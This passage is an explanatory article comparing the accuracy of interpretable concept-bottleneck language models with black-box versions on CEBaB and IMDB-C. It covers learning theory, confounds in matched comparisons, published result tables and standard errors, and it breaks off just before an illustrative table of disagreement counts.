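# Whether interpretable language models lose accuracy: the comparisons with black-box models

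## What is compared when an interpretable model is set against a black box

An interpretable language model is a program for processing text in which a person can read part of the calculation behind each prediction. The readable part may consist of scores for named concepts, sentences picked out of the input, or stored examples that resemble the new text. Most neural networks have no such readable part. They turn text into a prediction by passing thousands of unlabelled numbers from layer to layer, so people call them black boxes. Machine learning researchers have long disagreed about whether making a model readable lowers its accuracy. For language models, they usually test this by training one model of each kind on the same task and comparing the scores.

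A classifier might assign one to five stars to restaurant reviews. A black-box version turns the review into a list of numbers and computes the stars from that list. An interpretable version might first score the review on food, service, noise and ambiance, and then compute the stars from those four scores alone. The four scores form a concept bottleneck, a layer whose units stand for named concepts and through which the prediction has to pass. The accuracy gap is the black box's accuracy minus the interpretable model's, in percentage points, so a negative gap means the interpretable model did better.

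### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

Such a comparison includes only some of the methods that make a model more understandable. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) use a causal test to decide which ones qualify. A model is interpretable by design if its readable components lie on the critical path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. In the restaurant example, raising the service score by hand should change the star rating.

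Post-hoc explanation instead applies a separate method to a finished model. The popular tools LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input word mattered by altering the input and recording how the output changes. A probe is a small extra classifier trained to detect a concept in the network's internal numbers. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a more general objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, and that one that agrees with it on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%.

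Post-hoc methods have the advantage that they cannot lower a trained model's accuracy, because they leave the model unchanged, as Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Explanations*. The question of lost accuracy arises only when researchers build an interpretable part into the model itself.

### The backbones and the scores

The backbone is the network that turns text into numbers, which the interpretable part or the ordinary classifier then uses. Four backbones recur in the published comparisons.

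The oldest black-box model in these comparisons is the LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) introduced in *Long Short-Term Memory*. It is a recurrent network, which processes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and carries a memory forward. In earlier recurrent networks, the training signal faded over long sequences. The LSTM keeps that signal constant inside special units, and learned gates control access to them. It could learn to connect inputs more than 1,000 steps apart.

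BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a transformer encoder whose representation of each token draws directly on the tokens to its left and right. During pretraining, it learned to recover a selected 15% of the tokens in a text, most of them hidden, from the context. The smaller version has 12 layers, 110 million parameters and 768 numbers per token; the larger has 340 million parameters. RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) has the same basic architecture but was trained for longer, in larger batches, on up to 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, and without BERT's secondary training task.

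GPT-2 is a decoder, a transformer in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. This makes it suited to generating text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says it was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text.

Researchers usually turn a pretrained backbone into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means adding an output layer and continuing to train all the parameters on labelled examples of the task. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the labelled data, tried four learning rates, and kept the one that did best on a development set, which is data reserved for such choices. The final score should come from a test set that was not used for training or choosing settings.

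Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model labels correctly. It can be misleadingly high when one class dominates. If 900 of 1,000 reviews are positive, a classifier that calls every review positive has an accuracy of 90%. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct) and recall (the share of examples in that class that the model labels correctly). In this example, F1 is about 0.95 for the positive class and 0 for the negative one. Macro F1, the unweighted average over classes, is about 0.47, which reflects the classifier's failure on negative reviews.

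### Why a constraint can cost accuracy, and why it can help

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse the price of readability without defining interpretability at all. They assume only that somebody can sort the models under consideration into interpretable ones and the rest, and can do so without looking at the training data. Call the whole set H and the interpretable subset H_I. Let R(h) be the error rate of a model h on new examples. Every member of H_I is also a member of H, so

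min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I.

Any definition of "interpretable" that works by excluding models leaves a subset of all models, so the most accurate interpretable model can at most tie with the most accurate model overall.

Training, however, rarely finds the best model in a set. It finds one that fits a finite sample. Let R* be the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on the task. The excess error of a trained model, its error above R*, then splits in two:

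excess error = approximation error + estimation error.

Approximation error is the distance from R* to the best model in the set. Shrinking the set can increase this error but never reduce it. Estimation error is the distance from that best model to the one training produced. Dziugaite and colleagues include R* in the approximation error, which doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same task. For a broad class of learning problems, theory bounds the estimation error by a quantity of order √(C/m), where m is the number of training examples and C is the capacity of the set, roughly the number of examples its models can fit whatever their labels. A smaller set often has a smaller C, so training needs less data to find a good model in it.

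An invented example shows how either error term can be the larger one, depending on m. The interpretable set has an approximation error of 4 points and an estimation error of 100/√m points. The unconstrained set has an approximation error of 1 point and an estimation error of 200/√m points, which corresponds to four times the capacity.

| Training examples | Interpretable: excess error | Black box: excess error | Accuracy gap |
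|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 1 + 20 = 21 | −7 |
| 400 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 + 10 = 11 | −2 |
| 10,000 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | +2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | +2.9 |

The lines cross at about 1,100 examples. Below that, the constraint helps because it keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the sample. Above it, the gap grows towards 3 points, the difference in approximation error, and more data will not close it. A result at one sample size is therefore weak evidence about results at another.

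The example treats an upper bound on the error as the error itself, and real cases can favour the constrained model less. When the larger set contains a nearly perfect classifier, its estimation error may fall at the faster rate C/m while the smaller set's still falls at the slower rate, and the small-sample advantage can disappear. Pretraining probably weakens the advantage too, since a backbone already trained on gigabytes of text needs fewer labelled reviews to produce a good classifier.

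A concept bottleneck restricts a model less than its shape suggests. Suppose BERT outputs 768 numbers, a linear layer A turns them into ten concept scores, and a second linear layer B turns those into five class scores. The product BA is a single linear map from 768 numbers to five, and with ten units in the middle it can equal any such map, so the model can compute anything an ordinary linear classifier on the same backbone could. The restriction comes entirely from requiring each unit to track one concept, such as the quality of the service, and nothing else. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) states that this requirement is harmless when the concepts preserve nearly all the information about the label that the input contains. If reviewers also take off stars for high prices, and no concept covers price, the approximation error rises.

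A constraint can also hurt by making a good model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. People can follow such rules, but under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn them in that form. An efficient algorithm does exist if the learner may instead return a very long list of requirements that must all hold, each met when at least one of three conditions is true. This long form can express every short rule, so a readable rule may be just as accurate but too hard to find.

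### The two positions

Researchers have long held that more interpretable models are usually less accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001, "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," a claim that Rudin quotes and disputes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still says that more accurate model families tend to be less interpretable. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes the loss as one of expressivity, the range of functions that a model can approximate. In language models, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) found that forcing more of a network's connections to zero made it easier to understand but worse at predicting text.

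Rudin is the best-known advocate of the opposite view, that a necessary trade-off is a "myth". Her 2018 paper criticizes a much-copied chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises, because the chart has no units on its axes and no data behind it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she wrote with colleagues, finds no scientific evidence for a general trade-off, though it reports that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. She explains the lack of a general trade-off by what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data with nearly equal error. Many data sets show this effect, and with so many good models, some are likely to be simple. In the terms used above, restricting the choice to the subset then adds almost no approximation error.

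How far this carries over to text is less certain. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data, and her argument depends on outcomes being noisy, so that even the best model often errs. She counts language and vision among the non-noisy problems and accepts that complex networks perform best on them. Some text tasks may fall in between, such as rating reviews, where two careful readers can disagree over whether a review deserves three stars or four.

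More recent claims about neural models are narrower. Barbiero and colleagues say that interpretable models now perform comparably to black boxes. Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, reject the idea of interpretability as a tax on capability, but they report a small, fixed offset that does not grow with scale, which is still a loss of capability. Rossberg and colleagues call the matter contentious. The white paper *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why, since it prints a chart of the trade-off and also tells regulators that accuracy and interpretability do not necessarily conflict.

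Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare different things. No one disputes that the best possible interpretable model can be no more accurate than the best possible model of any kind. Rudin's claim is about the models people actually train on the data they have. Only experiments that isolate the effect of the interpretability constraint can show how large the accuracy gap is between those models.

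### What a matched comparison holds equal

In a matched comparison, both models have the same backbone, training data and labels, and receive equal tuning effort and compute. They also need the same test examples and metric, or their scores are not comparable at all.

The interpretable model and the black box need the same backbone because a change of backbone can easily affect scores more than the interpretability constraint does. Devlin and colleagues built the smaller BERT to the same size as the first GPT, with a nearly identical architecture apart from the direction of attention. BERT averaged 79.6 on the GLUE collection of language tasks, and GPT averaged 75.1. An interpretable model built on BERT that ties with a black box built on GPT has therefore very likely lost several points to its interpretability constraint.

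Tuning is harder to check from a published table, and an under-tuned baseline is the first of four ways in which a gap can mislead. Liu and colleagues retrained the smaller BERT with the same architecture but different optimisation settings and only full-length sequences. Its F1 on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD 2.0 rose from the published 76.3 to 78.3, while its score on SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews, barely changed (92.5 against the published 92.8). They concluded that the original model "was significantly undertrained". Many of the differences that papers on interpretable models report are no larger than two points. Repeated runs can also affect a comparison. Devlin and colleagues found fine-tuning of the larger BERT unstable on small data sets, so they restarted it several times and kept the run that scored best on the development set. A team that does this for its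 own model but runs the baseline only once gives its model more chances to score well. A comparison can also put the interpretable model at a disadvantage. Rudin asks whether anyone would think it fair to judge interpretable models by comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

Extra labels can give the interpretable model a less obvious advantage. Training a standard concept bottleneck requires a label for every concept as well as one for the task, so the restaurant model learns from five labels per review and the black box from only one. If the two are equally accurate, the extra labels may have offset a loss of accuracy from the constraint. Researchers can correct for this by also training the black box to predict the concepts, without using those predictions to predict the stars.

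A small test set can produce or hide an accuracy gap between two models by chance. On 500 reviews, a gap of one percentage point is five reviews, and another sample of 500 could easily reverse it. How large the test set must be depends on the standard error of the difference in accuracy.

Finally, the prediction may bypass the readable part. Some designs add a side channel, an unlabelled path from the backbone to the output, to recover the accuracy that a strict bottleneck loses. Gao, Meng and colleagues still class these hybrids as interpretable by design, but acknowledge that their explanations correspond less closely to the computation. In the extreme case, the prediction depends only on the side channel. The food and service scores still appear on the screen and the accuracy equals the black box's, but setting every concept score to zero would leave the star rating unchanged. Even without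 a side channel, a concept's score can carry more information about the label than its name implies, a problem known as leakage. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) therefore plots each trained model's accuracy against a measure of its interpretability, so that a model that matches the black box without using its concepts is not counted as a success.

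## One concept bottleneck on four backbones: LSTM, GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa

Tan, Bo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, put the same concept bottleneck on an LSTM, GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, and compared each with an ordinary fine-tuned version. On data with human concept labels, the three transformers lost between 0.4 and 3.1 points of accuracy. The LSTM gained 16 points on restaurant reviews, from which they inferred that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "is not necessary". That inference depends on how well they had trained the ordinary LSTM, and on how much the bottleneck model benefited from concept labels that were not used to train the ordinary one.

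### From a review to a star rating

The model works in three steps. The backbone f turns the review x into a representation z, a list of several hundred numbers pooled from the vectors of all the tokens. A new linear layer p turns z into one number per concept, and a sigmoid function squeezes each of these activations into the range from 0 to 1. A linear classifier g then computes a score for every possible star rating from the activations alone. The whole path is

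x → z → c → y.

Earlier concept bottlenecks for images had shrunk one of the network's layers to one unit per concept. Tan and colleagues added a separate layer instead, because they expected shrinking a language model's layer to a few units would damage the representation.

The main data set is CEBaB, which consists of restaurant reviews rated from one to five stars. It has 1,755 reviews for training, 1,673 for development and 1,685 for testing. Human annotators marked each review as positive, negative or unknown on food, service, ambiance and noise. "Unknown" means the review doesn't mention that aspect, and 79% of reviews don't mention noise.

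Suppose a customer writes that the food was excellent and the room quiet and pretty, but that the waiter forgot the table twice. With invented activations and weights, the last step for two of the five ratings might look like this:

| | Food | Service | Ambiance | Noise | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | | |
| Weight for four stars | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
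| Weight for five stars | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.0 |

The four-star score is 2 × 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 = 1.5, which is higher than the five-star score of 0. Each product of a weight and an activation is that concept's contribution, so a reader can see that poor service kept the model from predicting five stars. If someone raises the service activation to 0.9 by hand, the four-star score becomes 2.2 and the five-star score becomes 2.8, so the model predicts five stars.

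Tan and colleagues ran this kind of intervention on the BERT and GPT-2 versions. To mark a concept as negative, unknown or positive, they set its activation to the 5th, 50th or 95th percentile of its values on the training data. Accuracy rose substantially as they corrected more concepts, and fell when they set concepts at random. The model therefore meets the causal test for interpretability by design. But leakage is still possible, because the classifier g receives the exact activation, such as 0.83 or 0.91, rather than just the word "positive".

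### Joint, sequential and independent training

The bottleneck model must learn to predict both the concepts and the star ratings. Tan and colleagues tried the three training methods developed for image models.

In joint training, the backbone, the concept layer and the final classifier all learn at once, from a single loss:

L_joint = L_CE(g(p(f(x))), y) + γ · L_CE(p(f(x)), c).

L_CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The first term penalises wrong star ratings, the second penalises wrong concept predictions, and γ sets the weight of the second term. Tan and colleagues tried γ from 0.1 to 1.0 and found 0.5 best, but warn that the results are sensitive to this choice.

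In sequential training, the backbone and the concept layer learn only from the concept labels. The researchers then freeze both and train the classifier g on the concept layer's activations, so g can adapt to errors in them. Independent training is the same except that g learns from the human concept labels. At test time, g then receives predicted activations, which are noisier than the labels it learned from.

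Unlike these two methods, joint training uses the star labels to train the backbone, and it predicted both stars and concepts better than either of them. For image models, the three methods had performed about equally well. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the size and pretraining of language models, which give a backbone the capacity to learn concepts and stars together. They add that joint training makes the activations "better aligned with the task labels", which can also be a sign of leakage. They used joint training for all the results below.

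### Labels from ChatGPT, and mixing examples

Human concept labels are expensive because someone has to read each review in full. Tan and colleagues had only 200 IMDB film reviews with concept labels, and used 100 for training, 50 for development and 50 for testing. Two master's students had labelled the reviews for acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography. Later papers call this data set IMDB-C. The task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative.

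To get more labels, they used ChatGPT with GPT-4. First they gave it the human concepts and asked for other important features. For restaurants they kept six of its suggestions (cleanliness, price, location, menu variety, waiting time and waiting area), which brought the total to ten concepts. They dropped parking, Wi-Fi and suitability for children because hardly any reviews mention them. For films they added soundtrack, directing, background setting and editing, for a total of eight. Then they showed ChatGPT three labelled examples, one of each kind, and had it label the missing concepts. They also had it label new reviews, which added 2,000 restaurant reviews and 1,000 film reviews to the training data.

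ChatGPT's labels agreed with the human ones in 69% to 79% of cases for restaurant reviews and 61% to 73% for film reviews. On noise, ChatGPT was right 77.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had answered "unknown" to every review (78.7%).

A method called concept-level MixUp is supposed to make the model less vulnerable to such errors. It averages pairs of training examples and trains the model on the averages. For two reviews, it draws a number λ between 0.5 and 1 and computes

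z = λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂,  c = λc₁ + (1 − λ)c₂,  y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

It mixes the representations z because two texts can't be averaged word by word. If λ is 0.8 and the food label is positive (1) for the first review and negative (0) for the second, the model has to predict a food score of 0.8 from a representation that is 80% the first review. Since λ is at least 0.5, the first review makes up at least half of each mixture, so mostly human-labelled and mostly ChatGPT-labelled mixtures can still be counted separately in the training loss.

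### The accuracies

The table shows each model's accuracy in percent, which Tan and colleagues averaged over six runs, and the accuracy gaps in percentage points. "Augmented" data include ChatGPT's labels and the added reviews, and they used MixUp only on these data.

| Data | Backbone | Black box | Bottleneck | Gap | Bottleneck with MixUp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB, original | LSTM | 40.57 | 56.47 | −15.90 | – | – |
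| | GPT-2 | 66.69 | 64.04 | +2.65 | – | – |
| | BERT | 68.75 | 67.27 | +1.48 | – | – |
| | RoBERTa | 71.36 | 70.98 | +0.38 | – | – |
| CEBaB, augmented | LSTM | 43.34 | 54.54 | −11.20 | 59.67 | −16.33 |
| | GPT-2 | 67.26 | 63.57 | +3.69 | 65.54 | +1.72 |
| | BERT | 71.81 | 68.23 | +3.58 | 70.58 | +1.23 |
| | RoBERTa | 73.12 | 69.85 | +3.27 | 72.88 | +0.24 |
| IMDB, original | LSTM | 68.25 | 68.50 | −0.25 | – | – |
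| | GPT-2 | 71.67 | 70.05 | +1.62 | – | – |
| | BERT | 80.50 | 77.42 | +3.08 | – | – |
| | RoBERTa | 84.10 | 82.33 | +1.77 | – | – |
| IMDB, augmented | LSTM | 90.50 | 93.02 | −2.52 | 94.35 | −3.85 |
| | GPT-2 | 97.64 | 96.85 | +0.79 | 97.89 | −0.25 |
| | BERT | 98.89 | 97.62 | +1.27 | 98.18 | +0.71 |
| | RoBERTa | 99.13 | 98.45 | +0.68 | 99.69 | −0.56 |

Without MixUp, the three transformers lost accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.7 points. Any single gap of this size might be due to chance, but twelve losses out of twelve are unlikely to be. The LSTM gained accuracy in every comparison, though only by a quarter of a point on the original film reviews.

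The augmented film reviews are the only data on which a transformer with a bottleneck beat its black-box version. With MixUp, GPT-2 led by 0.25 points and RoBERTa by 0.56, while BERT stayed behind. These leads are small, since 0.56 points is about six reviews in a thousand, but the black-box RoBERTa already got 99.13% right and left little room for improvement. The comparison is also uneven, because the black boxes trained without MixUp. MixUp began as a training method for ordinary classifiers and doesn't need concepts, since it can average representations and star labels alone, so a black-box RoBERTa might have gained just as much from it.

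The original film scores are the least trustworthy rows in the table, because six of the eight accuracies cannot be means of six runs on 50 test reviews. With 50 reviews, each run's accuracy is a multiple of 2%, so the mean must be a multiple of a third of a point. A reported accuracy of 80.50, for instance, falls between 80.33 and 80.67. Averaging over batches instead of reviews could produce such numbers, and so could a different test set.

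### Why macro F1 is so much higher than accuracy

Tan and colleagues also report macro F1, which on CEBaB is 9 to 21 points higher than accuracy for every model. The black-box LSTM, for example, labels 40.57% of the original reviews correctly but has a macro F1 of 60.67. Macro F1 as normally calculated can exceed accuracy, but gaps this large on a five-way task would require a very odd pattern of errors from every model. On the two-way film task, macro F1 is never higher than accuracy.

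One way of calculating F1 would produce both patterns. Suppose the evaluation code treats each rating as a yes-or-no question, such as "does this review have four stars?", computes one F1 for the yes answers and another for the no answers, and averages them all. The no answers are easy, because most reviews don't have four stars. Let a be the accuracy and n the number of classes, and assume that the classes are equally common and the errors evenly spread. The F1 of the yes answers is then a, and that of the no answers is 1 − (1 − a)/(n − 1). With five classes, the average of the two is

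(5a + 3)/8.

For the black-box LSTM, GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa on the original reviews, the formula gives 62.9, 79.2, 80.5 and 82.1. The reported values are 60.67, 77.25, 78.71 and 80.17, all about two points lower, as one might expect if the ratings are not equally common. With two classes the formula reduces to *a*, so the inflation disappears, as it does on the film reviews. The match is only circumstantial evidence about the code, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

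The result depends on the metric. Under this formula, a one-point difference in accuracy shrinks to 0.6 points of F1, so a loss is easier to miss. The bottleneck has a higher macro F1 than the black box on GPT-2 (77.75 against 77.25) and BERT (79.24 against 78.71), but lower accuracy on both. Accuracy is the safer measure here because there is only one way to compute it.

### Is the trade-off "not necessary"?

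Tan and colleagues offer the LSTM as a counterexample to the claim that readability always reduces accuracy, and one fair counterexample would be enough to refute it. They also write in the same paper that a concept bottleneck can hurt performance on the task, and their results with transformers support this. The evidence against a trade-off therefore comes from the smallest backbone, and mostly from one data set.

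The black-box LSTM was almost certainly a weak baseline. Apart from the sigmoid, it can compute anything the bottleneck model can, since two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. The bottleneck model's 56.47% therefore shows that an LSTM of this size can reach about 56%, and that the black box scored only 40.57% because training failed to find a good solution. Its word vectors were pretrained, but the rest of the network was trained from scratch on 1,755 reviews. Tan and colleagues tried five learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1, but they list one best rate for each backbone and none for the black box separately, so the chosen rate may have suited the bottleneck model better. With 2,000 more training reviews, the black-box LSTM still reached only 43.34%.

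The other problem is that only the bottleneck model was trained on the concept labels, which gave it extra supervision. A label such as "food positive, service negative" shows a small network what was good and bad in a three-star review, which helps a lot when it has few training examples. The LSTM may have improved because of these labels rather than because its predictions had to pass through the concepts.

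A black box trained on both kinds of label would separate the two effects. It would have two outputs attached to the representation z, one for the concepts and one for the stars, and it would learn from the same joint loss. The only difference from the bottleneck model is that its star prediction would come straight from z. The bottleneck model's gain over the ordinary black box is then the sum of two parts:

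bottleneck − ordinary = (two-output − ordinary) + (bottleneck − two-output).

The first part is the effect of the extra labels, and the second is the effect of the constraint. If a two-output LSTM scored 58% on CEBaB, the labels would have added 17.4 points and the bottleneck would have removed 1.5. If it scored 45%, the labels would have added 4.4 points and the bottleneck another 11.5, which would be evidence for the view of Tan and colleagues. The same test could show a larger loss for the transformers. If the extra labels added two points to BERT's score, its bottleneck would have removed 3.5 points, not 1.5.

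Tan and colleagues did not run this baseline. The closest published test is an ablation (adding or removing one component at a time to see what each contributes) in *CLMN* (2025), which describes a concept-based language model that also learns logical rules. Adding a concept loss to that model "barely weakens" its performance on the final task. If the labels did nothing for accuracy there, they may do little for BERT and RoBERTa too, and the accuracy losses in the table would then be about right. The result is much less informative about an LSTM, which has far more to learn from each label.

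The LSTM's gain supports Tan and colleagues' narrower claim that concepts can guide small models with little pretraining towards better predictions. This is a reason to collect concept labels, but it doesn't show that a model has to predict through them or that it can do so without losing accuracy.

Tan, Cheng and colleagues repeat the stronger claim, that the LSTM results suggest the trade-off is not necessary, in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)*, a short version for the 2025 IJCAI conference. Their summary table also has numbers in the wrong columns. It lists a task accuracy on CEBaB of 94.4% for BERT with a bottleneck and MixUp, against 80.5% for the black box. In the 2023 paper, 94.4% is that model's accuracy on the concepts, and 80.5% is the black box's accuracy on film reviews. The correct task accuracies on CEBaB are 70.58% with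 the bottleneck and 71.81% for the black box, so the table shows a gain of 14 points where the bottleneck model actually loses about one.

### SparseCBM: the same comparison on more backbones

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity-Guided Holistic Explanation for LLMs*, repeated the comparison, keeping BERT and RoBERTa and adding DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and three sizes of OPT, a family of decoders similar to GPT-2. They also introduced a model called SparseCBM. An ordinary bottleneck shows how the concepts lead to the stars but not how the backbone arrived at the concepts. SparseCBM gives each concept its own subnetwork by setting most of the backbone's weights to zero and keeping those that matter most for that concept. With four concepts, each subnetwork keeps at most a quarter of the weights. A reader can then see which weights produced the service score, though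 the subnetworks overlap.

The accuracies are averages of three runs:

| Backbone | CEBaB: black box | Bottleneck | SparseCBM | IMDB-C: black box | Bottleneck | SparseCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.3 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 77.1 | 76.5 | 76.9 |
| BERT | 67.9 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| RoBERTa | 71.8 | 70.1 | 70.3 | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| OPT-125M | 70.8 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 84.3 | 81.8 | 82.6 |
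| OPT-350M | 71.6 | 69.9 | 68.2 | 86.4 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 74.7 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 88.4 | 85.7 | 86.6 |

The black box scored higher than the plain bottleneck in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 1.9 points, and higher than SparseCBM in all twelve, by an average of 1.8. The paper's conclusion that SparseCBMs "match the performance of full LLMs" is therefore too generous, and its earlier phrase "a slight dip" is more accurate. The sparse subnetworks added another layer of explanation with almost no loss beyond that of the plain bottleneck.

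The largest gap is 6.4 points, for DistilBERT on CEBaB. The black-box DistilBERT scored 70.3%, which is 2.4 points higher than BERT, the larger model it was distilled from. Perhaps DistilBERT suits this task, but the BERT baseline may also have been undertrained. If BERT could match DistilBERT's score, its bottleneck would lower accuracy by 3.4 points instead of 1.0. No baseline in this paper learned from both concept and star labels either. In one experiment, the researchers trained one DistilBERT on concepts and another on stars.

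### CLIF, and why scores from different papers don't mix

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIF*, tested the bottleneck on GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa and on two newer, larger backbones, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B. They study influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. They gave 100 randomly chosen reviews an obviously wrong label, measured the damage, and then repaired it by setting the weight of those reviews to zero. Their "baseline" is the bottleneck model before this damage. Their results on CEBaB, which reach 82.68% for Qwen and 84.35% for Llama, show that larger backbones make better bottleneck models. They did not test a black box, so the results do not show whether the accuracy gap has changed.

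Mislabelling 100 training reviews lowered the five models' accuracy on CEBaB by between 2.0 and 2.9 points. In the earlier papers, putting a bottleneck on a pretrained backbone typically lowered accuracy by about as much.

On CEBaB, the papers overlap as follows:

| Backbone | Model | Tan, Bo and colleagues | Tan, Chen and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Black box | 66.69 | – | – |
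| | Bottleneck | 64.04 | – | 68.13 |
| BERT | Black box | 68.75 | 67.9 | – |
| | Bottleneck | 67.27 | 66.9 | 71.28 |
| RoBERTa | Black box | 71.36 | 71.8 | – |
| | Bottleneck | 70.98 | 70.1 | 71.51 |

The two 2023 papers agree to within a point, and both find a small loss for BERT and for RoBERTa. Sun and colleagues report higher bottleneck scores, by four points for GPT-2 and BERT. In every comparison within one paper on this data set, the bottleneck made those two backbones less accurate. It appears to improve GPT-2 by 1.4 points and BERT by 2.5 when Sun and colleagues' bottleneck scores are compared with the black-box scores from Tan, Bo and colleagues. But the papers used different training settings. For example, Sun and colleagues used batches of 64 reviews instead of 8, and a learning rate for GPT-2 ten times smaller. Chance can also add to the differences. The notes to the code for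 the original comparison, *CBM NLP* (2023), say that fixing the random seed doesn't seem to fix the starting parameters, and advise users to run the code "multiple times to get good scores".

Even within CLIF, the scores may not be comparable. Macro F1 is 10 to 12 points above accuracy for GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, as in the 2023 papers, but less than one point above it for Qwen and Llama. Sun and colleagues probably scored the two groups with different code, so the 11-point rise in accuracy from RoBERTa to Qwen may come partly from the change in scoring and not only from the larger backbone.

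Concept accuracy varies far more between the papers than star-rating accuracy does. For BERT on CEBaB, the bottleneck's concept accuracy is 93.65% in the original comparison, 83.2% in the SparseCBM paper and 74.64% in CLIF. CLIF's figure covers 13 concepts instead of four, which could explain much of its drop. The other two papers, both from 2023, use the same four concepts and the same data split. One difference between them is the weight γ, which the SparseCBM paper gives as 5.0, while the original lists 0.5 as the best value and 1.0 as the highest it tried. But a larger γ makes the concepts count for more in training, so it should have raised the concept score, which is instead ten points lower. Tan and colleagues use this score as their measure of interpretability, so the interpretability side of the trade-off is less certain than the accuracy gap.

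## What a one-point accuracy gap means statistically

On the original CEBaB restaurant reviews, RoBERTa labelled 71.36% correctly as a black box and 70.98% with a concept bottleneck. CEBaB has 1,685 test reviews, so this gap of 0.38 points is about six reviews. Chance can produce such a gap in two ways. The bottleneck model might have done better on a different sample of 1,685 reviews. Training is also partly random, so running the same program again gives a slightly different model. To judge whether the bottleneck lowered accuracy, we need to know how large both effects are.

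### The standard error of one accuracy

Suppose a model would label a share p of all restaurant reviews correctly. On a random sample of n reviews, its accuracy will miss p by some amount, and the typical size of the miss is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The formula treats each review as a coin toss that lands heads with probability p. One toss has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging n independent tosses divides the variance by n. About 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of p.

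For the black-box RoBERTa, the four test sets give these values, in percentage points:

| Test set | Reviews | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB, original | 1,685 | 71.36 | 1.1 | ±2.2 |
| CEBaB, augmented | 2,185 | 73.12 | 0.9 | ±1.9 |
| IMDB, original | 50 | 84.10 | 5.2 | ±10.1 |
| IMDB, augmented | 1,050 | 99.13 | 0.3 | ±0.6 |

Tan and colleagues added 500 restaurant reviews and 1,000 film reviews for testing. The sizes given here for the augmented test sets include both old and new reviews, on the assumption that they were tested together, as the paper's definition of the augmented data implies. The rise from 84.10% to 99.13% on film reviews therefore comes from a different test as well as more training data.

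On the 50 original film reviews, each review accounts for two percentage points of accuracy. The largest gap on these reviews, 3.08 points for BERT, equals about one and a half reviews.

These standard errors may be too small, because the formula assumes independent reviews. If a test set contains several edited versions of one review, a model will tend to get them all right or all wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated reviews. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced the standard correction for such clusters to language model testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines still report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

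### Counting only the reviews that separate the models

Both models were tested on the same 1,685 reviews. If each had been tested on a separate set of that size, the variances of the two accuracies would add, giving the gap a standard error of √2 × 1.1, or about 1.6 points, and a 95% range of about ±3 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares using the same test for both models to giving two students the same exam instead of exams from different years. A ten-point difference means more on the same exam, because neither student can have had easier questions.

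A black box and a bottleneck on the same backbone will stumble over many of the same reviews. Those reviews lower both accuracies equally and have no effect on the gap. Only the reviews that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect it. Tan and colleagues did not publish these counts, so the ones below are invented to match RoBERTa's accuracies, with such disagreements on 10% of the reviews:

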